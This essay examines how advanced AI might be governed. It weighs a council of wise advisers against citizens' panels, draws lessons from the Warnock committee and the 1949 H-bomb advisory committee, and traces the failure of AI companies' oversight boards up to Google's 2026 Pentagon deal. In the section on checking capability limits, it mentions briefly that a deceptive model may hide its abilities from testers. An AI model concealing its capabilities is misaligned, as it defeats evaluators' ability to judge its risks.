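Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer people a council of wise advisers as an option, so nobody knows how it would have compared with governments and companies. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls on this subject give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals. Someone who prefers "government" in a survey may be thinking of a parliament, a regulator or a president, and might trust one of them much more than another.

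### Joining a council to a public panel

A council is short of input legitimacy and a citizens' panel is short of expertise and speed, so it makes sense to combine them. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes dividing the work into stages. Citizens would decide beforehand which values matter, how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. When something goes wrong, experts would diagnose it and officials would respond within those limits. Citizens would meet again afterwards to judge whether everyone had behaved properly.

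This gives the slower panel the questions that can wait and the council the urgent ones, and it fits Tucker's idea of setting a clear goal before handing over power. Its weak point is the wording of the limits. Suppose the panel decides in January that no lab should release a model that poses "a serious risk to public safety". In September the council gets a model that will probably speed up vaccine research, but the testers' best guess is that it has a 1% chance of helping a terrorist. The council has to decide whether 1% is serious, which gives it back most of the panel's power. The panel could set a number instead, but it can't foresee every danger, and testers can rarely measure one that precisely. Reviewing the decision later does little good if the damage is permanent.

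Another option for public participation, listed in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is an expert group with money to commission public deliberation on AI. The group could use existing assemblies, for example by paying a standing assembly on climate change to consider the environmental effects of AI and supplying it with expert evidence. A council could do this fairly cheaply and quickly. But it would choose the questions and the evidence, so it could ask the public about energy use and keep the decision about the next model for itself. To prevent that, the assembly would need the right to choose some of its own subjects and call its own witnesses.

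A panel of forty citizens could also sit beside the council, with the power to send a decision back. The council would publish its recommendation, the panel would hear the arguments over a couple of weekends, and the council would have to reply in public before anything took effect. This would add perhaps a month, which is tolerable for most releases but much too long for an emergency. The citizens would need to see some confidential test results, which a lab would be nervous about showing to forty strangers. If the lab showed them only a summary, whoever wrote it would have considerable influence over the panel's decision.

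All these designs need a rule for when the council and the panel disagree. If the council can overrule the panel, the public's say is only advice, and people may feel more cheated than if nobody had asked them. If the panel can overrule the council, it is hard to see why the council's members had to be especially wise. A legislature has the best claim to settle the disagreement, because voters can remove its members. It would consider both opinions and have to explain publicly why it rejected one.

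## What a council would be asked to decide

The case for a council of wise advisers depends a good deal on which questions the council would be asked. Advanced AI raises roughly four kinds of questions, and wisdom is the right qualification for answering only some of them.

| Kind of question | Example | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Can this model help an untrained person build a biological weapon? | Technical knowledge |
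| Acceptable risk | How likely may a disaster be before someone refuses the release? | A vote on the general limit, and good judgment in cases it doesn't settle |
| Purpose | Should scarce computing power go to curing diseases or to automating offices? | Public debate with wise advice, and a vote if everyone needs the same answer |
| Distribution | Who receives the gains from AGI? | A vote |

Whether a model can help build a weapon is a question of fact, not values. Testers can set two groups of novices a harmless task that resembles part of the real one, give only one group the model, and compare how far they get. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features they share include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.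 Finding out whether a model has reached one takes biologists, security researchers and a lot of computing time. A retired judge on the council could usefully ask whether the testers had tried hard enough, but couldn't run the test.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis gives this work to his proposed standards body, which would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his rivals Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have different plans. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. All three are concerned with the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about who should make the final decision after testing, when the question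 is no longer purely factual.

METR (2025) published a sample safety framework for companies to adapt, which lists "risk analysis" and "risk acceptance determination" as separate steps. Suppose testers estimate that releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, and that its medical uses will save 2,000 lives. The expected deaths are 1,000, so someone who only counts lives would release it. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths might refuse, without getting the arithmetic wrong. The people who would bear the risk have the best claim to set the general limit on how much is acceptable. Wise advisers could help with a case that nobody foresaw when setting that limit, or when the one in 1,000 estimate is little better than a guess.

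The case for wise advisers is strongest on questions of purpose, because no test can answer them. Hassabis writes that these questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", and that every part of society should help to resolve them. Many don't need a common answer, since one person can use AI to work less while another uses it to write operas. But a government with one large computing centre has to choose what to run on it, and a thoughtful council could help by describing what each choice would neglect.

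On distribution, economists can estimate what a policy would cost and who would gain. The DeepMind Institute's essay on eleven economic policies is an example. But every council member, however wise, also belongs to some group that would gain or lose, such as shareholders. Taxes and benefits are ordinary matters for elected politicians, even when the sums are very large.

Most decisions mix these kinds of question. Two twentieth-century committees had to separate them under pressure, and governments treated their advice very differently.

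### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, often producing more embryos than they transfer to the patient. No British law stopped scientists from using the spare embryos for research. After alarm in the press, the government announced an inquiry in 1982. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* describes how officials, who usually relied on medical experts, looked instead for an "outside chairman". They chose Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher.

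Her committee had sixteen members, including obstetricians, a developmental biologist, a part-time judge, a theologian, social workers and the vice-president of an advice service for immigrants. Doctors and scientists were in the minority. Ministers asked the committee to consider developments in human fertilisation and embryology, including "what policies and safeguards should be applied", and to make recommendations. The members decided that abortion and contraception fell outside their task. They took evidence from about 300 organisations and experts. They also received 695 letters and submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*).

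The committee received irreconcilable evidence on embryo research. Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, so no benefit could justify destroying it. Others thought it was a collection of cells that deserved no special protection, or only some protection, to be weighed against the benefits of research. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) sets out the committee's own position. The members thought that when a person's life begins looks like a factual question but is partly a moral one, so they went straight to the question of how people ought to treat an embryo. They concluded that the law should give embryos some protection, though not the status of a living child, and that scientists should need a licence to study them.

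They also wanted a time limit. The members admitted that an embryo develops continuously and that no single stage stands out biologically, but they thought "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested seventeen days, when the nervous system starts to form. The British Medical Association preferred fourteen, and other groups wanted to stop when the embryo begins or finishes attaching to the womb. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, proposed fourteen days because a heap of cells called the primitive streak appears on about the fifteenth day. It is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper, and after it forms, the embryo can no longer split into identical twins.

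Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since a fifteen-day-old embryo is hardly different from a thirteen-day-old one. They also complained that the committee had avoided the basic question of whether an embryo is a person. Cavaliere replies that these critics misunderstand the committee's job, which was to find a compromise that people with incompatible beliefs could accept. That seems right, although reaching a compromise doesn't prove that people who consider the research murder are mistaken.

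Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the most permissive recommendation passed by only nine to seven. The report named the dissenters and printed at length the reasons of the three who opposed all research.

Most politicians who spoke in Parliament's first debates on the report were hostile to the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but the bill never became law. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows how scientists fought back by emphasising that the research could help parents avoid passing on genetic diseases. In an April 1985 poll, support rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers mentioned that benefit. Meanwhile, two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority,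 which supervised the research until Parliament could decide.

In April 1990, MPs rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, an account by the Christian Institute, a campaign group. The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, had told them that the government took "no collective stance" and that each of them should vote according to conscience, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Five days before the vote, doctors in London had announced the first pregnancy after genetic screening of an embryo. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that the resulting Act made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days. Warnock's committee had proposed a workable rule, but getting it through Parliament took six years of lobbying and a medical advance.

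### The General Advisory Committee

The General Advisory Committee, by contrast, consisted entirely of scientists and engineers. Its nine members advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had won Nobel Prizes in physics, and James Conant was president of Harvard. A council of the wisest people on nuclear weapons in 1949 would probably have included most of its members.

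In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Commission asked the committee whether the United States should respond with an "all-out" effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The committee heard from a State Department official, the Commission's intelligence staff and several military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

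The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report with the technical facts about the hydrogen bomb. The members thought nobody could be sure a design would work without building and testing it, but that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Once engineers could ignite it, they could make it as powerful as they liked by adding cheap fuel, up to the limit of what an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it recommended developing atomic weapons for use on the battlefield and studying how to produce more nuclear material.

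All eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the country to commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They thought that using it would mean slaughtering civilians over a vast area, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

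In a separate opinion, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. They argued that even without inspectors, existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The Commission passed on the advice with a memorandum, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, in which it conceded that it could not finally resolve the problem. The committee reviewed the question in early December, and no member wanted to change position. President Truman nevertheless ordered work on the bomb on 31 January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own within three years.

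Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. The members were right about the American programme, which succeeded well within five years, but they seem to have judged the Soviet one less well, writing that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would have the weapon within a decade. The American programme may have sped up the Soviet one, though, and nobody can know how Stalin would have responded to the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

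### Why one body's advice became law

Both committees had fairly narrow questions. Warnock's members could recommend a limit on embryo research without settling the law on abortion. The question about the Super was even narrower, but its answer depended on how the Soviet Union would behave, and Fermi and Rabi wrote that nobody could separate it from "broad national policy". Whether to release a frontier model is a similar question. The decision concerns one product on one date, but that product may design drugs, write malicious software and replace clerks, and the case for holding it back depends on what a rival will do. A council would find it easier to decide whether a chatbot should present itself to children as their friend.

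The British government also wanted an answer. It had no law and an anxious public, and it wasn't defending a policy of its own. Truman wanted one too, but he needed a response to the Soviet bomb, and advice to refrain was hard to present as a response. For AI, there seems to be real demand for an answer on testing. The American government had no established rules when it froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the heads of three leading labs are asking for some. There is much less sign that any government wants a committee's advice on what AGI is for.

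Another advantage of the fourteen-day limit was that anyone with access to a laboratory's records could check it by counting the days. In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, kept embryos alive for almost two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both ended their experiments by the fourteenth day or when the primitive streak formed, although only the British team was legally required to. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could check a ban on hydrogen bombs once a bomb reached a full test, though early design work would have been easier to hide.

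A limit on what an AI model can do is harder to check than either. The result depends on how skilfully testers question the model, and a deceptive model may conceal what it can do. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter. That makes sense when models improve so fast, but a lab can't know a year ahead what it will have to pass. Rules about procedure are closer to Warnock's, because it is easy to check whether a lab gave outside testers access thirty days before a release, even if the testers then disagree about what they found.

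It also helped that the embryo limit barely affected research for a long time. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when researchers still struggled to keep embryos alive and fourteen days seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*. Until 2016 they could keep embryos alive for only about seven days, so for more than thirty years after Warnock's report the rule banned research that nobody could do. Governments could likewise agree on AI limits before any model reaches them, while no company has a finished product to lose, but they would probably have months rather than decades to do so.

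Rivalry was the biggest difference. Warnock's committee deliberately made its recommendations for the United Kingdom alone. It could do so safely because a foreign laboratory that studied embryos for twenty days was no danger to Britain. The General Advisory Committee had to persuade a president that the country would be safe even if its enemy built the weapon. A council that wanted to delay a frontier model would have to make a similar argument about foreign labs. Its argument might be harder to make than Oppenheimer's, because he could cite a stockpile that made retaliation possible, whereas a lead in AI might help the leader build the next model sooner.

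A council could hope for something like Warnock's success on questions a country can settle for itself, such as children's chatbots. But the most consequential decisions, which Hassabis's proposal is supposed to address, mostly resemble the decision on the hydrogen bomb, in that one country cannot settle them alone.

### Weeks instead of years

Warnock's committee took two years to report, and Parliament took another six to legislate. If an AI commission started now and kept to that timetable, a law would pass in about 2035. Hassabis thinks there is an even chance of AGI by 2030.

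The General Advisory Committee needed only a weekend because its members already knew the physics, had access to secret information and had held sixteen earlier meetings. Working this quickly meant that they heard only from officials, soldiers and fellow scientists. They also ran out of time, and told the Commission that they hoped to return in December to "many of the questions which we could not deal with".

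Hassabis suggests that labs should share a model with the standards body up to thirty days before release. If testing takes three weeks, a council that waits for the results has nine days to read them, deliberate and write its advice. If five labs each released a major model every two months, the council would have thirty to consider each year, with two or three under review at any time. Twelve eminent people with other jobs couldn't give each of them proper attention. In May 2026, Axios quoted Hassabis as calling Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had caught businesses and governments unawares, "a good warning shot across the bow". To advise on such a model in time, a council would have to start thinking about it before it appeared.

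Warnock's committee offered a partial solution by separating the decisions that needed to last from those that needed to be quick. It wanted Parliament to fix the time limit and a licensing body to judge each project. That body would also publish guidance on what research was unacceptable, and revise it as science and public attitudes changed. For AI, a public panel and a legislature could set the general limits. Testers could then apply them to individual models and send the council only the cases they couldn't settle. In July Hassabis told Axios he wanted the standards body running within months. It could start with voluntary reviews while the slower work went on, much as Britain's voluntary licensing authority did after 1985.

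The British arrangement has mostly lasted well. Emma Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, concludes that the report has held up over time. Members of a parliamentary committee that later reviewed the 1990 Act also found its foundations sound, but they thought that the Act and its regulator "were struggling to come to terms with advances in technology", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. AI changes much faster than IVF, so general limits on AI would need scheduled reviews from the start, perhaps every year.

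### What the mandate should settle

A council's mandate would have to specify who can send it questions. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers about the Super, and ministers set the questions for the Warnock committee. Governments, legislatures and the labs should all be able to send questions to an AI council, and it would be sensible to let a minority of members, say four out of twelve, open a subject themselves. Otherwise a majority comfortable with the labs could keep an awkward question off the agenda.

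The wording needs care too. Warnock's committee had to decide what ministers meant by "potential" developments, and settled on those it could realistically foresee. For an AI council, the definitions of "frontier" and "release" would matter a great deal. Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks that the standards body keeps up to date, so whoever chose the benchmarks would also decide which models a council could consider. "Release" would have to include a lab's internal use of a model.

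Besides setting deadlines, the mandate must say what happens when the council misses one. If the lab may then go ahead, it has a reason to hand over its test results late and disorganized. If it must wait, members who can't win the argument can block a model by prolonging the discussion. One remedy is to start the review period only when the testers confirm that they have everything they need, and to allow a single extension of fixed length. If the council still hadn't decided by then, a named official would do so, with access to any views the members had written down.

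Members should publish their dissents. Warnock's report showed that the committee was almost evenly divided on creating embryos for research, and Parliament could take that into account. The General Advisory Committee recorded the disagreement between six of its members and two others, but not the view of Seaborg, who had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he couldn't conclude the country should hold back. Time's *National Affairs* reported that at a 1954 hearing over Oppenheimer's security clearance, a government lawyer questioned him about his claim that the meeting had shown "surprising unanimity". Published dissents do give opponents arguments to use, and some members may write for the newspapers instead of their colleagues.

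Another reason to copy the General Advisory Committee's format is that it kept the members' shared account of the weapon apart from their recommendations, which they signed separately and attached to the report. A president who rejected the moral argument could still use the technical one. An AI council could likewise first report what the testers found and how sure they were, then let each member explain what they think should be done, which would also make it harder to present a preference as a finding.

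Someone must have a duty to reply to the council's advice. The government turned Warnock's main recommendation into a clause that MPs could accept or reject, and Clarke didn't tell them how to vote. Truman never had to answer Oppenheimer's committee in public, because its report stayed secret until 1974. The members had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the weapon, but it chose secrecy instead. A mandate could require the head of the lab, or a minister if the question came from the government, to publish a reply within two weeks and give reasons for rejecting any part of the advice.

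The mandate should also protect the members. The government took away Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, after hearings that examined his 1949 advice in detail. A lawyer asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." Advisers who expect similar treatment for unpopular advice will be tempted to give safer advice. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule against dismissing members for their opinions.

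A council also needs an end date. Warnock's committee dissolved once it had reported, so its members gained nothing by enlarging their own role. But a committee that has dissolved can't answer an urgent question the following year, and it loses the kind of knowledge that let Oppenheimer's committee work so fast. A three-year term, after which the council closes unless a legislature votes to renew it, would keep most of the advantages of both a temporary and a standing body.

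The hardest rule to write is one that stops the mandate from widening. A council that handled model releases well would soon get requests to advise on AI in schools, then on unemployment, and each step would look reasonable. Oppenheimer's committee went beyond its question in a single weekend, when the Commission asked about an all-out effort to build the bomb and six members replied that it should "never be produced". Advisers should be free to offer such opinions, but a council should not be able to use a veto to enforce them. The simplest safeguard is to list the council's subjects in a law and let only the legislature add to the list.

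Limits, like mandates, can widen. The three members of Warnock's committee who opposed all embryo research predicted in 1984 that pressure would weaken the restrictions on its length and type. They were partly right, since the Christian Institute points out that the 1990 Act allowed experiments only for research into infertility, contraception and congenital disease, and that a ministerial order changed this in December 2000. The fourteen-day limit has lasted much longer, perhaps because it was easy to remember and only Parliament could change it. In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, completed a review of the rule and found a strong case for extending it to at most thirty days, under strict conditions. It had also worked on a nationwide public dialogue about the rule, described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). Nuffield's recommendation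 is only advice, so the limit will stay at fourteen days unless Parliament changes it.

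## What happened to the oversight boards of AI companies

AI companies have been inviting outsiders to advise or restrain them for more than ten years. DeepMind was one of the first, and its attempts are the closest test so far of Hassabis's idea, because he helped design them and looked for roughly the kind of people he might now want on a council. None of the attempts lasted, and afterward he doubted that boards were much use.

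### One meeting at SpaceX

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, set two conditions. Google would not use the lab's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and an ethics board would oversee the lab's work. The agreement reportedly gave this board the final say over any AGI the lab built, which was more formal power than almost any later company oversight board has had. The companies never published a list of the board's members.

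The board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted the meeting. The guests included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. They were successful, clever and unusually well informed about AI, and two or three of them might well have been on a list of Silicon Valley's wise advisers at the time.

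The board's members also had business interests at stake. Page and Schmidt led the company the board was meant to restrain. In June, Musk had agreed by email with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, on the outline of a new AI lab. Four months after the SpaceX meeting, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis had discussed his plans with people who would soon fund his main competitor, and the board never met again.

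An ordinary disclosure form might not have revealed this conflict of interest, because OpenAI didn't exist in August. To prevent it, the members would have had to promise not to fund or join a rival for some years, and Musk would presumably have refused. Few people took AGI seriously in 2015, and many of those who did were keen to build it. Many more people take it seriously now, but the sums of money involved are also much larger.

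### Nine seats that nobody filled

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would put its businesses under a new parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to make DeepMind a more independent company within the group and negotiated for years to achieve this. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes the board they had in mind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent ones. They considered Angela Kane, a German diplomat who had been the UN's high representative for disarmament, and sounded out Barack Obama.

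The board's design protected DeepMind from Alphabet much better than it protected the public from both companies. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed and each side's three members voted together, the three outsiders would have decided the outcome, because either side would have needed two of them to reach a majority of five. But if DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, perhaps on releasing a profitable model that worried everyone else, they would have outvoted the outsiders six to three.

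Google had strong reasons to refuse. It was covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year at DeepMind, and in 2019 it wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed. Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, was rebuilding the company's products around AI. If he accepted the plan, Google would keep paying for the research but might lose control of the results, possibly to a board on which Alphabet had only a third of the votes. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Two years later, after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with the company's other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of both.

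DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google in 2014, because they could still turn the offer down. They used it to get a promise of a board but left the details for later, when they depended on Google for their salaries and computers. Anyone who wants a lab to accept a council should probably settle its members and powers while the lab still needs something from them.

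DeepMind gave one group of outsiders real access. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers, later chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel could question staff, commission its own audits and publish what it found, but it couldn't block any of the company's decisions. In its 2018 report, the panel urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Alphabet. That November, DeepMind announced that the health team would move to Google, and the panel came to an end because the reorganisation left it without a role.

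### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis concluded that he had been working on the wrong solution. He told Mallaby that he had wanted safety arrangements that didn't rely on anyone's good faith, but that these are very hard to achieve. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. He thought a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that people who write a charter years ahead will probably set the wrong limits. He thought it was better to earn Google's trust by working closely with it, so that he could take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

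This view has merit, because someone inside the company hears about a problem months before any outside board does and can often fix it with a conversation. The SpaceX meeting had also shown Hassabis how badly a board can go wrong. But if he tried to talk Google out of something dangerous, people outside would probably not know, whether he succeeded or failed. Such influence also depends on one person keeping both his position and his principles. The view is hard to reconcile with a council that could block a lab's decisions, though it would fit one that privately advised executives who trusted it.

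In 2026 a dispute over military work gave some indication of how much a seat at the table was worth.

### The Pentagon contract

DeepMind's ban on military work had been weakening for some time. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026). It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without those bans. He later told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed, because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

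Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop these exclusions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously used only for foreign companies. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse.

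Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) also quotes a clause that denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

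Google defended the contract as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company's government work was in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson added that Google still opposed the two uses that worried its staff. Pentagon officials say they don't want to use AI in those ways either, but won't let a private company make the final decision. Hassabis had earlier argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that AI companies therefore needed to work with governments.

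The Pentagon's point about the final say deserves more weight than Google's critics usually give it. Voters can remove a president but not Alphabet's board, so a company that vetoes a government's lawful decisions has the same legitimacy problem as a council would. The employees' best reply, in their letter, was that harmful uses on classified networks could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google therefore can't check whether the Pentagon keeps a promise about how it should use the AI.

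Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent this. In the weeks before the signing, he wrote a 25-page proposal for something like a small council inside Google, with seven senior staff appointed by the company's chief scientist. The cloud division, which sells to the government, would get two seats, and members would sit out decisions on their own deals. The council could only advise and delay contracts by up to ten days. But a yearly report to the company's AI staff would list every time management overruled the council, and Google couldn't dissolve it without notice.

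Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, their junior colleagues gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed the deal a few weeks later, and Turner left in June. He thinks the outcome refutes Hassabis's view of trust. "If his seat were worth what he says," Turner writes of Hassabis's seat at the table, "you'd expect more to show for it." Hassabis had that seat throughout, yet the employees who raised ethical concerns got no binding concessions.

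The result fits Turner's view but doesn't prove it. Hassabis may have prevented worse terms, as Turner admits, and a board might have approved the same contract. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. If Google had refused, the military would still have had powerful AI, though Turner hoped that a refusal by a company of Google's size would encourage others.

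Two months earlier, in February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So an internal review could stop a project when the reviewers knew what it was for. A contract for "any lawful purpose" doesn't specify a use for them to review, and an outside council would have had the same difficulty.

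Turner also criticises people outside the company. He says that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed on stage to ask the AI safety association he leads for a statement and a poll of its members, and that neither appeared. He adds that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed a call for red lines on AI, stayed publicly silent about this dispute. This is one disappointed man's account, and the three may have thought a statement would achieve nothing. But selectors would probably shortlist all three for a council, and advisers who go quiet when a powerful government is involved would be of little use in the hardest cases.

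The dispute continued through the year. In June, Collins reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026) that a Google director had resigned over the contracts. In August, Hassabis gave up daily management of the lab, saying he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left at the same time to start a company. Turner had wanted Dean to threaten to resign over the contract, but there is no public evidence that Dean left because of it. For *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), Biddle interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined the lab to work on electricity grids and quit in October over its military work for the United States and Israel.

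Other employees are trying to gain influence without leaving. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98% of the lab's members of the Communication Workers Union backed a bid for recognition, although the wider staff hadn't voted. The members want the old ban on weapons restored, a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds, and an independent ethics oversight body similar to what the founders failed to get. Google replied that it had always valued constructive dialogue with employees.

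In November two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said on 1 December that staff in the London office would vote soon. A union's members could stop work, a power that neither the ethics board nor Turner's review body had.

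### Two boards that could only advise

Google's other experiment with outside advisers was much shorter. In March 2019 it announced an eight-member council that would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Google had no duty to follow the council's recommendations.

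More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some critics objected to a member who ran a drone company. The economist Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it before its first meeting.

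Google seems to have wanted a politically varied group, which is a reasonable aim for a body that advises on contested questions. But it chose the members itself, without a published procedure, so it had no good answer when people asked why it had included James. The UN's scientific panel survived a similar objection to its Russian member because 117 governments had voted for the list. Google's council had also made no decisions that anyone might have wanted to defend, so scrapping it was the easiest way for Google to end the argument.

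Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for much longer. It set up the board in 2018 with experts on AI, policing and civil liberties, who could see some products during development. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The board had real influence on this decision, though the technology was unreliable at the time and Axon had no finished product to give up.

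In 2022 Axon asked its oversight board about drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial. A few weeks later a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had learned of the announcement only shortly beforehand and pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

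So the board had more effect by resigning than by voting. A resignation works partly because it is public and members can't easily be accused of wanting something from it. But they can resign only once. After that, they can no longer see what the company does next, and the company can replace them with more agreeable people. Axon set up a new advisory council later that year. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the old board had advised against. The technology had improved by then, so the old advice may no longer have been right, but the members who gave it were no longer on the board to reconsider it.

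### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's board had far more power than an advisory committee. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its board kept control of the commercial company that OpenAI created in 2019 to raise money. Nobody could remove the directors, who had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Their legal duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to the investors.

By late 2023 the board had shrunk to six members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Hoffman had left in March because his investments in other AI companies created conflicts of interest, and two other members had also left. On Friday 17 November, four of the six removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave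 hardly any detail.

By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and was offering them jobs. Many employees had a financial reason to want calm, as they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on.

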